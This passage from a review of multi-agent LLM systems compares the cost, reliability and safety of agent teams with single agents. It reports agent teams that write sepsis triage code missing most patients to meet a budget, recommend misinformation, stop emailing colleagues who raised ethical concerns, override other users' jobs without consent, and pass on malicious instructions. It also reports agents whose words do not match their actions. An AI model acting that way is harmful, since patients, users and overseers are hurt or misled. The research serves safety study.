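The Chalmers sequence comes closest to beating the single agent on equal terms, using 17 per cent more tokens and costing 7 per cent more. It succeeded in ten more runs out of 90, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain. Its planner wrote down the expected answers before any agent wrote a test, while the single agent wrote tests straight away and corrected them after they failed. Telling the single agent to plan first might therefore have brought the same improvement without handoffs.

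These experiments do not show that teams keep their advantage when a single agent gets the same budget. The case for a team is strongest when a job splits into parts that agents can do at the same time. The case for adding checkers and planners is weak, because a single agent could do their work in an extra step.

### Stronger base models

Changing the model can matter much more than adding agents. When Sander and colleagues gave their five-agent team GPT-5.3-Codex, accuracy rose from 34.8 to 71.5 per cent, which put the team in the middle of the public ranking of systems using the same model. They did not test GPT-5.3-Codex in a single-agent system, so the result does not show whether the other four agents were still useful.

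Kim and colleagues report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence for it is less clear. Under their strictest test, teams still do well on the tasks that a single agent does well on, but the term in their equation that represents shrinking gains is not statistically significant (p = 0.105). Chance could also create part of the pattern, because a model that happens to do unusually well alone on 20 tasks will tend to look worse by comparison in a team.

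Even so, it is plausible that teams help less when a model already does well alone. On web research, the best of four teams raised GPT-5.2's score from 45 to 48 per cent, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36 to 50, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34 to 48. All three models have the same score on a general index of ability, so the gains tracked how well each model did this task alone. Choosing the best team after seeing the results exaggerates all three gains.

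Very weak models do not benefit either, as the GPT-5-nano results show. The calculation for checking agents predicts both effects, because the gain is small when a worker is nearly always wrong or nearly always right. A builder can therefore expect extra agents to help most on tasks that the base model solves some of the time, and should compare the team with a single agent again after each model upgrade. The newest models in these experiments date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

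### Which experiments measured a trade-off

Of the five main experiments, three measured a trade-off.

| Experiment | What it compared | Trade-off measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues | Accuracy, consistency, tokens and time for four team sizes | Yes: five agents gained 5 points of accuracy and used twice the completion tokens per solved task |
| Kim and colleagues | Accuracy, turns and tokens for five arrangements | Yes, although the unequal budgets blur it |
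| Agha and Miqdad | Success, consistency, time and cost for three designs | Yes: the sequence exchanged a little time for accuracy; the supervisor was worse on every measure |
| Huang and colleagues | Accuracy with and without a faulty agent | No: they measured fault tolerance through accuracy alone |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Reliability measures for 15 models | No: they varied the model and kept one agent design per benchmark |

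Only Rabanser and colleagues counted broken rules.

Average costs can also hide rare, expensive failures. In the comparison of 22 frameworks by Rasheed and colleagues, the 12 most consistent were between 74.6 and 75.9 per cent accurate on reasoning questions, at less than a fifth of a cent per question. But Upsonic spent $1,434 in one day because it kept retrying after it failed to extract answers, and Camel had not finished one set of questions after 11 days because its context kept growing. AutoGen and Mastra used up their quotas of model calls in exchanges between agents that did not improve the answers. A limit on retries and spending would have stopped all these runs early, but it would also cut off some long repairs that were about to succeed.

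## Experiments on safety in teams of agents

Researchers have also compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same base model. The teams are often less safe, sometimes by a wide margin, even though every member has had the same safety training. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the team's whole output can remove much of the difference, but results vary greatly between models and tasks.

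The experiments also measure different things. Some count the harm a team does during an ordinary job, as when the boiler repair team raises the burner's temperature limit. Others count how often a team obeys an attacker or a malicious user. One measures how well several users fare when their agents share a limited resource, where a bad result may be as minor as a user getting the wrong dinner.

### Patients against the budget

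In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Ten tasks involved writing consulting proposals and were based on conduct that US regulators had acted against. The other two involved writing programs. On average, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goals better than a single agent but scored lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but refusals account for only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap in the proposals. In a blind comparison of 74 proposals, human raters also judged the teams' work less ethical, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

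Some of the same researchers then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the tasks with five Claude models and concentrated on the two programs. One program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents are told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They can't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the budget pays for only 14 treatments. A program that keeps to the budget therefore misses at least half the cases.

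The other program recommends 50 of 90 news articles. Half of the 90 are misinformation, which tends to attract the most views, so a program that maximises views spreads misinformation. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or, for the news program, the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

A single agent did each job from start to finish. In the team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders could not message each other. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and design about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's.

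| Base model | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest safety gap between the team and the single agent on the news task and the largest on the other task. Testing it only on news would have made the team seem almost as safe as the single agent.

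Builders also cannot count on a newer model to remove the problem. Shen and colleagues found that the sepsis gap shrank from about 15 points with Opus 4.1 to less than one with Opus 4.5, but in the later study it was 35 points with Opus 4.6. Differences in team design may explain part of the change, since the coders in the earlier study had to approve each other's work. The earlier study found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents already scored low on ethics, or with GPT-5-mini, which had trouble sending the team's emails in the right format.

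### Diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility means that people who would deal with a problem if they were alone leave it to others when in a group. Social psychologists studied it in the 1960s among bystanders at emergencies. In the boiler repair team, the patch writer might leave overheating to the tester, the tester might check only that the burner stays on, and the approver might check only that the tests passed.

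Srinivasan and colleagues looked for this by having a language model read every agent's transcript. The model recorded whether any agent in a run tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sepsis patients, and tried to fix the problem. It also recorded whether an agent that noticed the harm said that another agent should deal with it, or argued that it needed no fixing. The model had to support each label with a quotation from the transcript. With Mythos Preview, the team was less likely than the single agent to test the program, to notice harm and, after noticing it, to attempt a fix, even though nine agents have more chances than one to do so.

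The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explain. Across the five models, the single agent's sepsis score was 24 points higher than the team's. After controlling for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. These behaviours therefore account for 84 per cent of the gap on this task, but only 16 per cent on the news task, where their contribution narrowly misses statistical significance.

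The researchers assigned the team designs at random, so the designs caused the gap. They only observed the behaviours, however, so the 84 per cent figure is an association. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels despite instructions not to reason backwards from the outcome.

Transcripts from Shen and colleagues contain similar failures. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks and left out the ethical limits. In the consulting teams, agents stopped emailing colleagues who had raised ethical concerns. In one software run, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had itself written a more balanced algorithm.

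Users often want an agent to keep to its assigned task. If the locator rewrote the patch writer's code whenever it disagreed, it could also cause harm. But no agent's task includes the safety of the finished product.

### Remedies that worked and remedies that didn't

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to make the team's programs as safe as the single agent's. In one version, the manager appoints one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager writes a safety specification before dividing the work and gives it to every coder. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the unaided team, in percentage points. Gains marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

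| Design | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Team with group chat | 12.5* | 4.3 |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5* |
| Team with lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining a lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy, though it closed only about two thirds of the gap on news. The lead alone worked very well on sepsis but had almost no effect on news. The two measures seem to work differently. With a lead, one of the agents tests the program and repairs it. The specification did not change how often agents tested, but probably made each coder more cautious.

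With Mythos Preview, the combination raised the sepsis score by 84 points, so the unaided team's programs must have caught at most 16 per cent of cases on average.

Group chat had inconsistent effects, raising the sepsis score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and lowering it by 3 with Opus 4.6. Mutual review did not reliably help either, whether by separate agents, fellow coders or the manager, even when prompts told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety was also ineffective, as was requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to know the safety goal for the whole system and have the authority to pursue it. In the consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead filled this role and raised the ethics score of Opus 4.1's proposals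 above the single agent's.

The safer sepsis program costs the hospital more. A gain of 31.8 points means it treats about nine more of the 28 sepsis patients. This adds roughly $310 to the average cost per patient if the program treats no more healthy people than before. Calls to the model for the lead and the specification add further cost.

A safety lead that can change any file also goes against least privilege, because an attacker who misled it could undo everyone else's work. A builder might prefer a lead that can only hold back a release, but the nearest equivalent in the experiment, a safety reviewer that could hold back one part of the program, did not reliably help. An untested compromise for the repair team would be a lead that can edit a separate copy of the whole program but needs an engineer's consent to release it.

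For a job that one agent can manage, a simpler option is to add two sentences to its prompt about its responsibility for safety. On the sepsis task, a single agent prompted this way did about as well as the team with both remedies.

### The Writer and the Safeguard

In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested giving responsibility for safety to a separate agent in OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply chains by writing and running code. In one version, a Writer agent produced the code and a Safeguard agent had to clear it before it ran. In the other, a single agent did both jobs. They tested the two versions on 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe.

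The version with two agents identified unsafe code better. Its F1 score was 8 per cent higher with GPT-4 and 35 per cent higher with GPT-3.5-turbo. F1 combines the share of unsafe code that the system catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, so the score doesn't show whether the gain came from fewer misses or fewer false alarms. The gain was much smaller with the better model, so current models may benefit less.

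This result is compatible with the later failure of mutual review because the checkers had different jobs. The Safeguard judged one piece of code at a time, whereas the reviewers in the sepsis teams had to foresee how one part of a program would affect patients once all eight parts ran together. A repair team could reasonably use a Safeguard to stop commands that delete files, but it needs an agent or an engineer to look at the whole heating program to catch an overheating boiler.

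### One agent for each user

Agents can also produce a poor result when each one serves its own user faithfully. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that serves a whole group with a team in which every user has an agent. The agents can message each other, but they have no common task, which makes them a looser sort of multi-agent system than the repair team. The study covers 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

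| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for all users | One agent for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share test machines before a release | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients share a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

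In the fourth setting, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams. It also did better in the nine scenarios that involve safety, such as a user needing to eat early because of a medication schedule.

In the computing setting, larger teams did worse partly because fewer of their agents acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues think that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. When an extra agent led the others and ranked jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

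Appointing a lead did not help the personal assistants, because the agent that placed the order often had not yet seen the user's request. The request had been sent to that agent in at least 94 per cent of cases, but the agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and allowed only a lead to order, 47 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they changed nothing. When the software blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded.

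More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for those that could, although both groups could read the patients' shared notes. Clearer instructions worked better, with success rising to 95 per cent when the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. The single agent succeeded in 84 per cent of cases, but it did not have these instructions.

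A good group result can also hide bad treatment of individuals. In the computing setting, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Opus 5 agents never interfered in this way.

### Malicious requests

Dividing a job can also disguise its purpose. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to single agents and to teams, and tested the same designs on ordinary tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

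| Design | Browser: harmful requests completed | Browser: ordinary tasks completed | Coding: harmful requests completed | Coding: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58% |
| Orchestrator directing each step of one worker | 3% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70% |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48% |

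The single agent refused 75 per cent of the harmful browser requests at the planning stage, while the orchestrator with four specialists refused only 45 per cent. A specialist that is asked for a single click has little basis for refusing.

No design was best in every setting. In the browser, directing each step of one worker reduced completed harmful requests from 10 in 100 to 3 in 100 without any loss on ordinary tasks, although a difference that small could be due to chance. In coding, the same design did more ordinary work but completed more than twice as many harmful requests. Two coding specialists did less ordinary work than a single agent and completed more harmful requests. The experiments used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models may refuse at different stages.

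An outsider can also attack a team through one of its members. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, sent a malicious instruction to one of them and recorded whether the laboratory did something dangerous. Agents often reworded the instruction and passed it on, which supports the prediction that harmful instructions spread through handoffs.

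The researchers compared adding general safety instructions to every agent's prompt with giving every agent a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses malicious instructions, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop them from spreading. To measure whether the defences made agents less willing to follow harmless instructions, the researchers sent individual agents unusual but harmless ones and counted how many they followed. The averages cover five OpenAI models.

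| Defence | Simulations without the dangerous outcome | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive false memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active false memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents safer but much less cooperative, whereas the false memories improved safety with no measurable loss of cooperation. With one version of GPT-4o, both kinds of instructions and the passive memory prevented the dangerous outcome in all 36 simulations. The active instructions cut acceptance of harmless requests from 92 to 17 per cent, while the passive memory left it at 92. GPT-4o-mini failed in half its simulations with or without the passive memory, so a builder would have to test the defence on each model.

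*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the "security tax" as a general trade-off in which stronger controls reduce harm but also degrade collaboration and task performance. This claim goes further than the experiment, which did not measure whether the laboratory finished its work. The experiment also found two defences without the tax.

### When safety costs usefulness

Whether an experiment finds a trade-off depends partly on how the researchers built it. In the sepsis task, each extra treatment costs money, so safety and savings nearly always move in opposite directions. The result shows which one a team favours when it has to choose, but it can't show that safer teams are less useful in general. Hagag et al. and Peigné et al. measured safety and usefulness on separate requests, so a design could improve both, hold one steady or harm both.

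| Change | Failure counted | Effect on safety or group outcome | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and specification, sepsis program | Harm from an ordinary job | Better | Worse: higher treatment costs |
| Safety instructions, laboratory | Obeying an attacker | Better | Worse: fewer harmless requests accepted |
| Active false memory, laboratory | Obeying an attacker | Better | No measurable change |
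| Step-by-step control, browser | Obeying a malicious user | Probably better | No change |
| Two specialists, coding | Obeying a malicious user | Worse | Worse |
| Clearer booking instructions, clinic | Poor group outcome | Better | The same measure covers both |

The clinic shows the clearest gain in both safety and service, because urgent patients benefit in both ways when they get an appointment in time. The agents there had also misjudged what their users wanted. Trade-offs are harder to avoid when users actually want something dangerous, such as a burner that never switches off.

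### From simulations to running systems

These percentages are poor forecasts of how a deployed team would behave. Mythos Preview's 59-point gap on the sepsis task did not carry over to the news task, even though both used the same team design. The simulations also force a conflict between goals, use small or synthetic datasets, and leave out the people who check most agents' work in production. An engineer checking the work might notice that a program treats almost no patients. However, Shen and colleagues point out that real projects involve many more documents, which gives a safety limit more chances to get lost.

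The behaviour seen in these experiments may carry over to real use better than the percentages do. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an agent that took part in a real cyberattack reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. This case shows that agents can rely on each other's judgement outside a safety experiment, but a single case can't show how often they do.

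Builders can measure the gap between a team and a single agent on their own work by giving both the same dangerous requests. Large studies use many tokens. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion. But a small test can still detect a large gap. If a single agent holds back 80 per cent of dangerous boiler patches and the team only 45 per cent, about 30 independent trials of each would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

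## What failure traces and deployment reports show

Comparing the boiler repair team with a single agent can show that the team lets more dangerous patches through, but not which of its agents let them through or why. Finding that out requires reading the traces. Researchers have classified more than a thousand traces from research systems, and a few companies have described what went wrong in systems they built for customers.

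### Fourteen types of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived their list of failure types from 150 traces, which they read with six expert annotators. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Annotators separately labelled some of the same traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

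A language model then used the definitions to label 1,642 traces from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, which both write programs. Its agreement with the human annotators was imperfect (kappa of 0.77), so the shares below are approximate, even though they are given with decimals.

| Category | Share of failures | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps 15.7%; not knowing when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the agent's role 1.5% |
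| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; not asking for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks 9.1%; missing or incomplete checks 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

An earlier version of the study covered about 200 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes that version's category shares as 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 per cent, so the categories stayed in the same order as more traces were added.

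These are shares of the failures that the model labelled, not the chance that a run will fail, and one run can contain several failures. A label marks where a failure became visible, which may not be where it began. For example, an agent may repeat a step because it has lost part of the conversation. A maintainer who only forbids repetition would leave that cause in place.

The mix of failures also depends on the system's design. Cemri and colleagues found fewer design and coordination failures in MetaGPT than in ChatDev, but more verification failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private context. Lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps, three of the fourteen failure types, don't occur in these systems because they presuppose a shared process. Other failures occur instead, such as an agent never discovering that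 another agent could do the job.

### Reliability, safety and maintainability in the traces

Most of the fourteen failure types make a system less reliable. If the repair team's tester misses its stopping point, it may repeat the same tests until the budget runs out, leaving the resident's boiler broken. Repetition and missed stopping points together make up 28 per cent of the failures, and ordinary software can catch many of them by limiting the number of steps.

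Verification failures are harder to catch because the run appears to have succeeded. ChatDev produced a chess program that passed review even though it didn't enforce the rules of chess. The reviewing agent checked whether the code would compile, but its instructions didn't include testing the program by playing a game. In the earlier calculation, a checker like this has a low d (the share of errors caught).

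None of the fourteen failure types concerns safety. A patch that raises the burner limit exactly as the bug report asks would count as a success, provided the team followed its instructions and checked the result. Failures of some types could still lead to harm. For example, disobeying a temperature limit in the specification is dangerous, but it gets the same label as using the wrong notation in a chess program.

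Agents acting against their own reasoning, at 13.2 per cent, may be the most troublesome type of failure for maintainability. If a tester writes that it "will now run the full suite" but runs only one test, a maintainer who reads the message may look for the fault elsewhere. The trace therefore needs to record the commands that agents ran as well as their messages.

Withheld information accounts for under 1 per cent, which seems to conflict with the Chalmers experiment, where a supervisor often failed to pass on an analyst's reasoning. The definitions probably explain some of the discrepancy. One example in the taxonomy is an agent that had the information that a login required a phone number but didn't pass it to its supervisor, which kept trying an email address. When an orchestrator drops a detail unnoticed, an annotator may record only the wrong answer that follows.

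### Two attempts to repair the systems

Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix two of the systems. In ChatDev, they first rewrote the role descriptions so that only the more senior agent could end a discussion. In a second version, they changed the workflow so that work returned for revision until the agent playing chief technology officer confirmed that the team had addressed every review comment, or until the work reached a maximum number of rounds.

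| System and tasks | Original | Better prompts | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 program-writing tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, standard short programming problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |

The gains on the 32 tasks were three and five more programs, which could be chance. The improved ChatDev still failed on 19 of the tasks. In AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen, a prompt that asked for verification helped more than dividing the work between a solver, a coder and a verifier, though the two changes did about equally well with GPT-4o.

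These repairs improved functional correctness somewhat. The extra rounds of revision in ChatDev required more model calls, though the comparison reports only accuracy. The comparison's main lesson for maintainers is that knowing the type of failure didn't lead to a fix that removed it.

### Old failures in newer models

Most of the traces come from models such as GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best. Anthropic quotes a builder of coding agents who said that inconsistency had been the main failure before current models. According to the builder, some runs worked, but quality fell as the context grew, and results varied too much for unsupervised use. This is one builder's impression, in marketing material for Anthropic's models.

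Failures of coordination and checking persist in newer models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a May 2026 experiment in which agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets and both kinds of failure occurred. One sequence of agents gave a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, the agents' criticism of one another suppressed a correct minority view.

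Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were spread among individual agents. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running on the other Claude models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Better models can evidently overcome this problem, but a model that reasons well alone may still do badly in a group.

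### How far to trust a company's own account

Company reports cover things that benchmarks leave out, such as updating agents while they are running. A single well-described case can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often, because companies seldom publish how many runs had no failures. They also tend to change the model, prompts and tools in the same months, so it is hard to tell which change caused an improvement.

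Companies choose what to publish. They are more likely to write about a system that reached customers than one they abandoned, and a company that sells agents has reasons to describe problems it has already solved. Statements against a company's commercial interest therefore deserve more weight. For example, Anthropic charges for the tokens that agents use, so its advice to use fewer agents is more persuasive than its claims about the benefits of large teams.

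### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, assigns parts of it to several subagents working in parallel, and combines what they find. Another agent then adds citations. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal test. The article doesn't give the underlying scores, so this could mean a rise from 20 to 38 per cent, for example, or from 50 to 95.

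One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent team divided up the companies and found the answer, whereas the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. Like the financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' experiment, this task splits into independent parts.

Better coverage required much more computation. Anthropic found that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On a public test of finding obscure information, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The multi-agent system's advantage may therefore come largely from using more tokens, and the published comparison doesn't show how well one agent would have done with the same number.

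The system was also hard to maintain. Early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The engineers responded with detailed task descriptions and rules for team size: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. They also found that small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. Their experience supports the prediction that a change to one agent spreads through free-text handoffs, although the engineers didn't measure how often this happened.

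Anthropic's agents were difficult to debug because they made different decisions from one run to the next, even with identical prompts. When users complained that the system missed obvious information, the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool, so they added full tracing.

Updates were also awkward because, at any moment, some agents are halfway through a long job, and new instructions could break the work they have already done. The company keeps both the old and new versions running while it gradually moves users to the new one. It also saves checkpoints so that a job can resume after an error without starting again, as Anthropic explains in a later summary. Checkpoints improve recoverability, one of the ISO sub-characteristics that none of the 106 papers on software tasks considered. However, these measures give the engineers more saved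 state and more versions to manage.

### Anthropic's later advice

Anthropic has since become more cautious. Its *Building multi-agent systems* advises starting with one agent and adding others only when there is evidence they are needed. The company's engineers had seen teams spend months on elaborate designs and then find that better prompts for a single agent worked as well. They estimate that a multi-agent system uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task.

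They also warn that a team often takes longer overall, despite working in parallel. This is compatible with the earlier article's finding that parallel work cut research time by up to 90 per cent, because that figure compares the research system with an older version that searched in sequence. A single agent might do less searching in total.

Anthropic's advice on dividing work conflicts with the design of the boiler repair team. The company says it is often counterproductive to separate agents by type of work, with one writing code, another testing it and a third reviewing it. In one of its experiments, agents with the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context it needs. An agent that changes the burner code should also write the tests for it, because the reasons for the change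 are already in its context. A second agent could work on the residents' app at the same time, provided the two parts communicate through a fixed interface. Parnas similarly objected to dividing a program by the steps in its flowchart, though he proposed dividing it by design decisions rather than by context.

A separate checking agent can still be worthwhile if it needs little context. It can test the finished program against the requirements without knowing how anyone wrote it. Anthropic considers the most significant failure of such agents to be approving the program after only one or two tests, and its remedy is to tell them explicitly to run the complete test suite. In the repair team, it would be safer for ordinary software to run all the tests and give the tester the results.

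### Cognition's change of mind

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in June 2025, within a day of Anthropic's article. Walden Yan, the co-founder who wrote it, was mainly concerned with coding. In an interview published as jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compared a divided task to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost along the way. If two agents are building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one might draw a background that belongs in Super Mario and the other a bird that suits neither game. Both have done their parts, but a third agent has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

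Two principles follow from this example. Agents should share their full traces, because a short message leaves out earlier decisions. Every action also contains unstated decisions, such as which code style to use or how to handle an unusual case, so agents that act in parallel are likely to contradict each other. *Cognition / Devin* summarises the argument as saying that reliability depends more on how builders manage context than on how many agents they use. By using a single agent, Cognition gained reliability and coherent code but gave up the speed of parallel work, and a long job could outgrow the agent's context.

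Ten months later, Cognition (2026) announced that it had added some multi-agent designs to Devin after all. The company now holds that several agents can contribute ideas and criticism as long as only one writes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a detailed summary of Yan's follow-up article, describes three designs.

In the first, one agent writes code and another reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and about 58 per cent of them are severe, such as errors in logic or security weaknesses. The figures don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses or how many of its warnings are wrong.

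The reviewer works better without the writer's context. It starts from the changed lines and reads whatever other code it needs, so hours of earlier work don't clutter its context. It can also flag an instruction that the writer simply followed, such as a user's request for an insecure design. The writer then decides which warnings to act on, based on what it has learned about the user's wishes.

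The principle of sharing everything applies to agents that build parts of the same program, because they must make compatible decisions. A reviewer, however, is useful because it doesn't inherit the writer's assumptions. Sander and colleagues suspected that a shared history made their approver too agreeable, and Cognition's experience is consistent with that. Even with a fresh context, a reviewer may share the writer's base model or be misled by the same comment in the code.

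The second design lets a small, fast model call a larger one. It was meant to save money, but the small model often failed to identify tasks beyond its ability. Pairing two strong models worked better but saved less money. In the third design, a manager agent divides a large project among worker agents. Each worker has its own virtual machine, as Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) explains, and the manager resolves conflicts between their changes. This improves scalability, since a project can cover many pull requests and last a week. The trade-off is that a discovery may not reach the workers whose tasks it should change, which ZenML lists as an open problem.

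Review requires more computation. Cognition wrote that one feature "massively increased" the company's own spending on tokens but left its code with far fewer bugs. The company considers this worthwhile for professional software. It has not published the spending or the number of bugs before and after.

The two companies disagreed less in 2025 than the titles of their articles suggested. Anthropic's subagents mostly read and reported back, and the company wrote that most coding offered fewer opportunities for parallel work. For the repair team, both positions support using one patch writer, an independent reviewer, and parallel locators with read-only access to the repository.

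### An engineering assistant in industry

*Design Patterns for Compound Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Engineering* (2026), a case study from TU Dresden, describes an assistant for engineers who use computer simulations to develop products. Some of its agents operate specialist tools, including software for processing simulation results, and others plan and coordinate the work. The assistant can also look up materials in a company's database and match an engineer's name for a component to the name in the simulation model.

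The design mainly improves functional suitability and interaction capability, since an engineer can ask for an analysis in ordinary language. Maintainability probably suffers, because each tool agent depends on outside software that can change, and component names differ between companies. The researchers evaluated the assistant with typical questions collected in workshops with practitioners, to get an initial indication of its performance and of how well people could interpret it. This test is much less demanding than months of reliable use. The patterns they derived are best read as advice from one project.

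### Up to 80 coding agents

Larger teams can run into problems that a team of four may never meet. The 2026 report describes internal experiments in which Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. The agents weren't working for customers, but the experiments show what happens when many agents change the same program.

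With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests merged into the main program fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but few were merged, often because one agent's changes conflicted with another's. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely because they rarely worked on the same files. The typical agent worked on files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged a high proportion of their changes.

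Adding agents to the older models therefore increased activity but also wasted work. Separate files reduced that waste and might also make later changes easier, although nobody tested this. Even when agents completed more changes, the games were all poor, with confusing controls and a speed unsuited to human players. It made little difference whether the prompt assigned roles, appointed a chief executive or left the agents to organise themselves.

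A search for security flaws suited a large team better, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic asked 45 agents to examine 15 open-source projects, check each other's findings and share what they learned. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the independent agents found nine that the team missed, even though the team used about four times as many tokens.

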